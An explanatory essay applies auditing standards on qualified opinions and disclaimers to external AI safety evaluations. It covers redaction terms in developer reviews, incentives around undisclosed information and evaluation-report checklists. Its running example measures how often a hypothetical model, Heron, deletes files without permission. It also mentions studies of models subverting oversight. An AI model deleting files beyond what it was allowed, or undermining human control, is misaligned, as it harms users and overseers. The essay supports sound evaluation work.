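The international standard *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report* requires an auditor who cannot get enough evidence to judge how serious any undetected errors could be. If they could be *material* (large enough to affect readers' decisions) but not *pervasive*, the auditor gives a *qualified opinion*, which approves the accounts "except for the possible effects of" whatever the auditor could not check. If they could be both material and pervasive, the auditor issues a *disclaimer*, declining to give an opinion.

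Errors are pervasive if they go beyond particular items in the accounts, affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concern disclosures fundamental to readers' understanding. The current Irish edition, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), keeps this definition.

A disclaimer is different from an *adverse opinion*, which means that the auditor had enough evidence and found the accounts pervasively wrong. AI evaluators should distinguish just as clearly between "We could not tell whether Heron is safe", which means more evidence is needed, and "Heron is unsafe", which means Heron needs to change.

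The standard requires the auditor to explain why the evidence is missing, and rules out replacing "except for" with "subject to" as too weak. In a disclaimer, the auditor writes that it "was engaged to audit" the accounts, not that it audited them.

If managers impose a serious limit after the work has begun, the auditor follows these steps:

1. It asks the managers to remove the limit.
2. If they refuse, it tells the board and looks for another way to get the evidence.
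3. If that fails and the possible errors are material but not pervasive, it qualifies its opinion.
4. If they could be pervasive, it withdraws where it can, and otherwise issues a disclaimer.

### One assessment with three different gaps

Heron's developer used the model for 200,000 internal runs between January and April, and the evaluator wants to know how often Heron deleted files without permission. The evaluator plans to read 3,000 transcripts drawn at random from the computing log. As with the earlier sample of that size, if the evaluator finds no unauthorized deletions, it can be 95% confident that they occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 runs.

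Suppose 40 of the 3,000 transcripts are corrupted and the rest contain no deletions. If all 40 of those runs had included a deletion, the rate in the sample would be 1.3%, more than ten times the limit the evaluator hoped to report. However, the file servers' separate deletion records show none for those runs. Under the auditing standard, the corrupted transcripts do not count as a limitation because another procedure supplied the evidence. The evaluator can report its conclusion without qualification and mention that it used the server records instead.

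**A gap limited to one team.** The robotics team accounts for 8,000 of the runs, and its servers keep neither transcripts nor records of deletions. The evaluator draws its 3,000 transcripts from the other 192,000 runs and finds no deletions. In the worst case, the overall rate could still be about 4%, so the gap is material, but it concerns only one team. A qualified conclusion might read:

> We are 95% confident that Heron deleted files without permission in fewer than one in 1,000 runs, not counting any deletions in the robotics team's 8,000 runs, which we could not examine because its servers keep no records.

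The evaluator still has to consider what those 8,000 runs were. If the robotics team is the only one that lets Heron work overnight without supervision, its runs may be the ones readers most need to know about. The evaluator could then reasonably treat the gap as pervasive, although it covers only 4% of the runs.

**A gap that affects everything.** The developer refuses to show the computing log and has its own staff pick the 3,000 transcripts. The evaluator asks the developer to reconsider, writes to the board, and requests the file servers' records, all without success. Deletions could be missing from any team's runs, so the evaluator should issue a disclaimer:

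> We were asked to assess how often Heron deletes files without permission. We give no conclusion, because the developer chose the transcripts we read and would not show us how many others exist.

An auditor in this position would normally withdraw. If the work is nearly finished, the standard also lets the auditor issue a disclaimer explaining the limit before withdrawing. For AI evaluators, the disclaimer is usually the better choice. A company that needs audited accounts has to find another auditor, which draws attention, but an AI developer in a voluntary assessment can carry on without a report. If the evaluator leaves quietly, the developer can avoid scrutiny just as it could if the assessment had never been announced.

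The evaluator should not soften the disclaimer by adding that the 3,000 transcripts looked fine. The standard forbids auditors to combine a disclaimer on the accounts as a whole with a clean opinion on part of them. Even discussing other important matters from the audit could make the accounts seem more credible than they are. An evaluator can still report on a separate question, such as how Heron did on hacking tests it ran itself. Similarly, an auditor may decline to judge a company's results for the year but approve its statement of what it owns and owes.

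### What publication terms let a reader infer

Even a well-worded disclaimer does not help if the developer can remove it. Some evaluators now publish the terms that govern their reports. METR put a note on independence at the top of its GPT-5.6 Sol report and has opened later reports with a *redaction summary*, which states what the developer could remove and whether that mattered. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) both include one. Apollo Research and Transluce announced their terms with OpenAI before starting work.

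| Assessment | What the developer can do to the text | What the evaluator tells readers | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Withhold approval; legally block risk conclusions based on non-public information | Review changed no conclusions or tone | The conclusions are METR's own |
| METR on four companies' internal agents | Redact its own non-public information, but not veto the report | Redactions METR judged highly relevant | METR thinks nothing important is missing without a note |
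| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic's misalignment section | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions and no changed conclusions | The full review is public |
| METR on Anthropic's automated research section | Redact non-public information | Whether Anthropic did so, and whether findings depended on it | Any important gap has a description |
| Apollo Research on subversion by OpenAI's models | Request redaction of confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions, and which questions it could not assess | Unfavourable conclusions should appear, perhaps without their evidence |
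| Transluce on OpenAI's alignment tests | Request redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Requests refused, and any meaningful effect on conclusions | Silence about an internal model means nothing |

Under the GPT-5.6 Sol terms, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text of METR's report, though METR was free to publish anything that relied only on information now public. METR's assurance covers only the published report, so a reader who finds no report on another model cannot tell from it whether a developer blocked one.

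The four-company report has the same weakness. METR let participants leave silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information, so readers know which four companies stayed but not whether another joined and left. METR also disclosed that companies had removed some interesting supporting details that the redaction summary doesn't mention, because METR did not consider them important enough. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A clean redaction summary therefore shows only that METR judged any omissions to be unimportant.

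An evaluator whose review is unredacted may still have seen little. Jurkovic and colleagues, for example, relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report and call their review relatively lightweight. A developer's own report can also leave out evidence without containing redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns Anthropic's February 2026 report. METR had no specific redactions to comment on, but the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

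According to Mowshowitz, who quotes Apollo's terms, Apollo will publish one report on training and another on evaluations, internal use and whether anyone would detect subversion. The terms forbid removing findings because they are unfavourable. This rule is valuable but hard to enforce, since damaging evidence is often also confidential, and an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI is citing confidentiality to avoid embarrassment. Apollo's right to explain the effect of each redaction probably protects readers more. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo as saying that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, which may leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users.

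Transluce will test at least one internal-only model but cannot publish the results. This ban leaves readers with less information but does not bias what they see, because it applies to good and bad results alike. A developer that decides case by case what can be published can remove mostly the bad results. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people outside OpenAI's management will see the unpublished results.

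The terms have still allowed at least one unwelcome conclusion to be published. In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Conclusions that rest on private facts

Buck suggests asking whether a report's conclusion depends on facts that the report does not state. If an evaluator writes that Heron deleted files in 12 of 3,000 runs, readers have to trust that the evaluator is not lying. If the evaluator writes that private evidence shows that the risk is low, readers also have to trust the evaluator's judgment.

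Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see this information and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions instead. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, replies that the field is too young to rely on private judgment. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and she doubts that anyone can develop safety standards without seeing the evidence.

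Her objection is strongest where experts could interpret the same evidence differently, as in METR's assessment of how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove, and other researchers might have reached a different conclusion from the redacted evidence. The objection is weaker for a simple count of deleted files, because other researchers would have much less to add.

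### Scoring what a developer did not disclose

An evaluator that rates developers has to give some score to what they keep private. Buck describes a dilemma. If the evaluator uses its best guess, a developer benefits from hiding anything worse than the guess. If it assumes the worst, the score may be far too low, and the developer can dismiss it. AI Lab Watch, a website that rated AI companies, at first gave Google a poor score for security because Google had disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind then said they found the site less credible.

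Suppose three developers deserve security scores of 40, 60 and 95. The evaluator knows these scores but not which developer deserves which, and disclosing the details would harm each developer as much as losing 25 points.

If the evaluator scores silence with a best guess and all three developers stay silent, each gets the average, 65. The best developer would rather disclose, because it would still have 70 of its 95 points after losing 25 for disclosing. The other two stay silent and each get their average, 50, because the middle developer would keep only 35 of its 60 points if it disclosed. The worst developer therefore gains ten points at the middle one's expense. Unravelling stops there because disclosing loses a developer 25 points. If the evaluator instead scores silence as zero, even the worst developer discloses, since it keeps 15 points.

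Now suppose that disclosure costs the equivalent of 100 points, perhaps because few customers look at the scores and developers care little about them. Nobody discloses under either rule:

| True score | Best guess, cost of 25 | Assume the worst, cost of 25 | Best guess, cost of 100 | Assume the worst, cost of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 40 | 65 | 0 |
| 60 | 50 | 60 | 65 | 0 |
| 95 | 95 | 95 | 65 | 0 |
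| Average error | 6.7 | 0 | 20 | 65 |

Assuming the worst is therefore perfectly accurate when developers respond to it and very inaccurate when they don't. It can also undermine itself, because staff who know their company deserves 95 won't take a zero seriously, and a score nobody respects gives developers no reason to disclose. The rule works better for a regulator or a large customer, whose decisions developers care about, than for a small nonprofit. Buck thinks it may be hard to persuade people to accept such scores, but that evaluators should plausibly try.

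An evaluator could also publish a best estimate and a verified minimum. Say a security rating has ten items worth ten points each. A developer discloses six items, which earn 45 points, and hides four. If similar developers average five points on each of those four items, the evaluator publishes an estimate of 65 and a verified minimum of 45.

In fact the hidden items deserve only two points each, so the true score is 53. Disclosing them would raise the minimum by eight points but lower the estimate by 12. If readers give the minimum a weight of *w* and the estimate a weight of 1 − *w*, the developer gains from disclosure only if

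53 > 45w + 65(1 − w), so w > 0.6

Publishing both figures is thus an honest way to report the score, but the developer's incentive to disclose depends on which figure readers use. This developer will stay silent if newspapers quote the 65, but will disclose if a customer buys only from developers with a verified score of at least 50. A reader deciding whether to give Heron access to sensitive files should use the minimum, while someone estimating the average risk across the industry needs the best estimate.

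### What Audit Cards ask evaluators to report

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard list of background facts for evaluation reports. Evaluators would justify their choices, state their assumptions and limitations, and cover six further subjects. To see how often reports included these facts, the researchers scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on advanced AI systems. A report got two points on a subject for thorough coverage, one for minimal coverage and none for omitting it.

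| Subject | What the report should state | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | Scope, purpose, and when the findings will be out of date | 1.25 |
| How | Procedures, and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Type of access, safeguards, computing power, time and funding | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the evaluators were chosen and paid | 0.15 |
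| Review | Independent checks, and how to request corrections | 1.10 |

The two lowest scores concern the facts that readers most need to judge selective disclosure. Only seven reports described access and resources, none of them thoroughly. Only three gave any information on integrity, and all three came from developers, so every report in the sample by an outside evaluator scored zero on integrity. No report stated what would make its findings obsolete. Official guidance did little to help, since only eight of 21 laws, standards and company policies called for reporting on integrity and only two called for reporting on access.

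The scores measure what reports disclosed, not how well the work was done. A report could earn full marks for review by stating that it had no outside review and justifying this. The sample was small and predates the redaction summaries of 2026, so it probably understates what the best evaluators now report. Staufer and colleagues also acknowledge that fuller reporting takes time from evaluators who have little to spare, and that readers may be unable to check what a card states. An evaluator could make its card more useful by listing the requests that the developer refused, as Transluce plans to do.

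### Questions to ask of any report

- Which version of the model did the evaluator test, and who uses that version?
- Where the evaluator found no evidence of a problem, how many cases did it examine, out of how many?
- Who chose those cases?
- What did the evaluator ask for and not receive, and why?
- Which conclusions depend on the developer's word or on evidence that readers cannot see?
- Could the developer block or redact the report, and did it?
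- Would readers have heard about the assessment if it had gone badly or ended early?
- What change to the model or its use would make the findings out of date?
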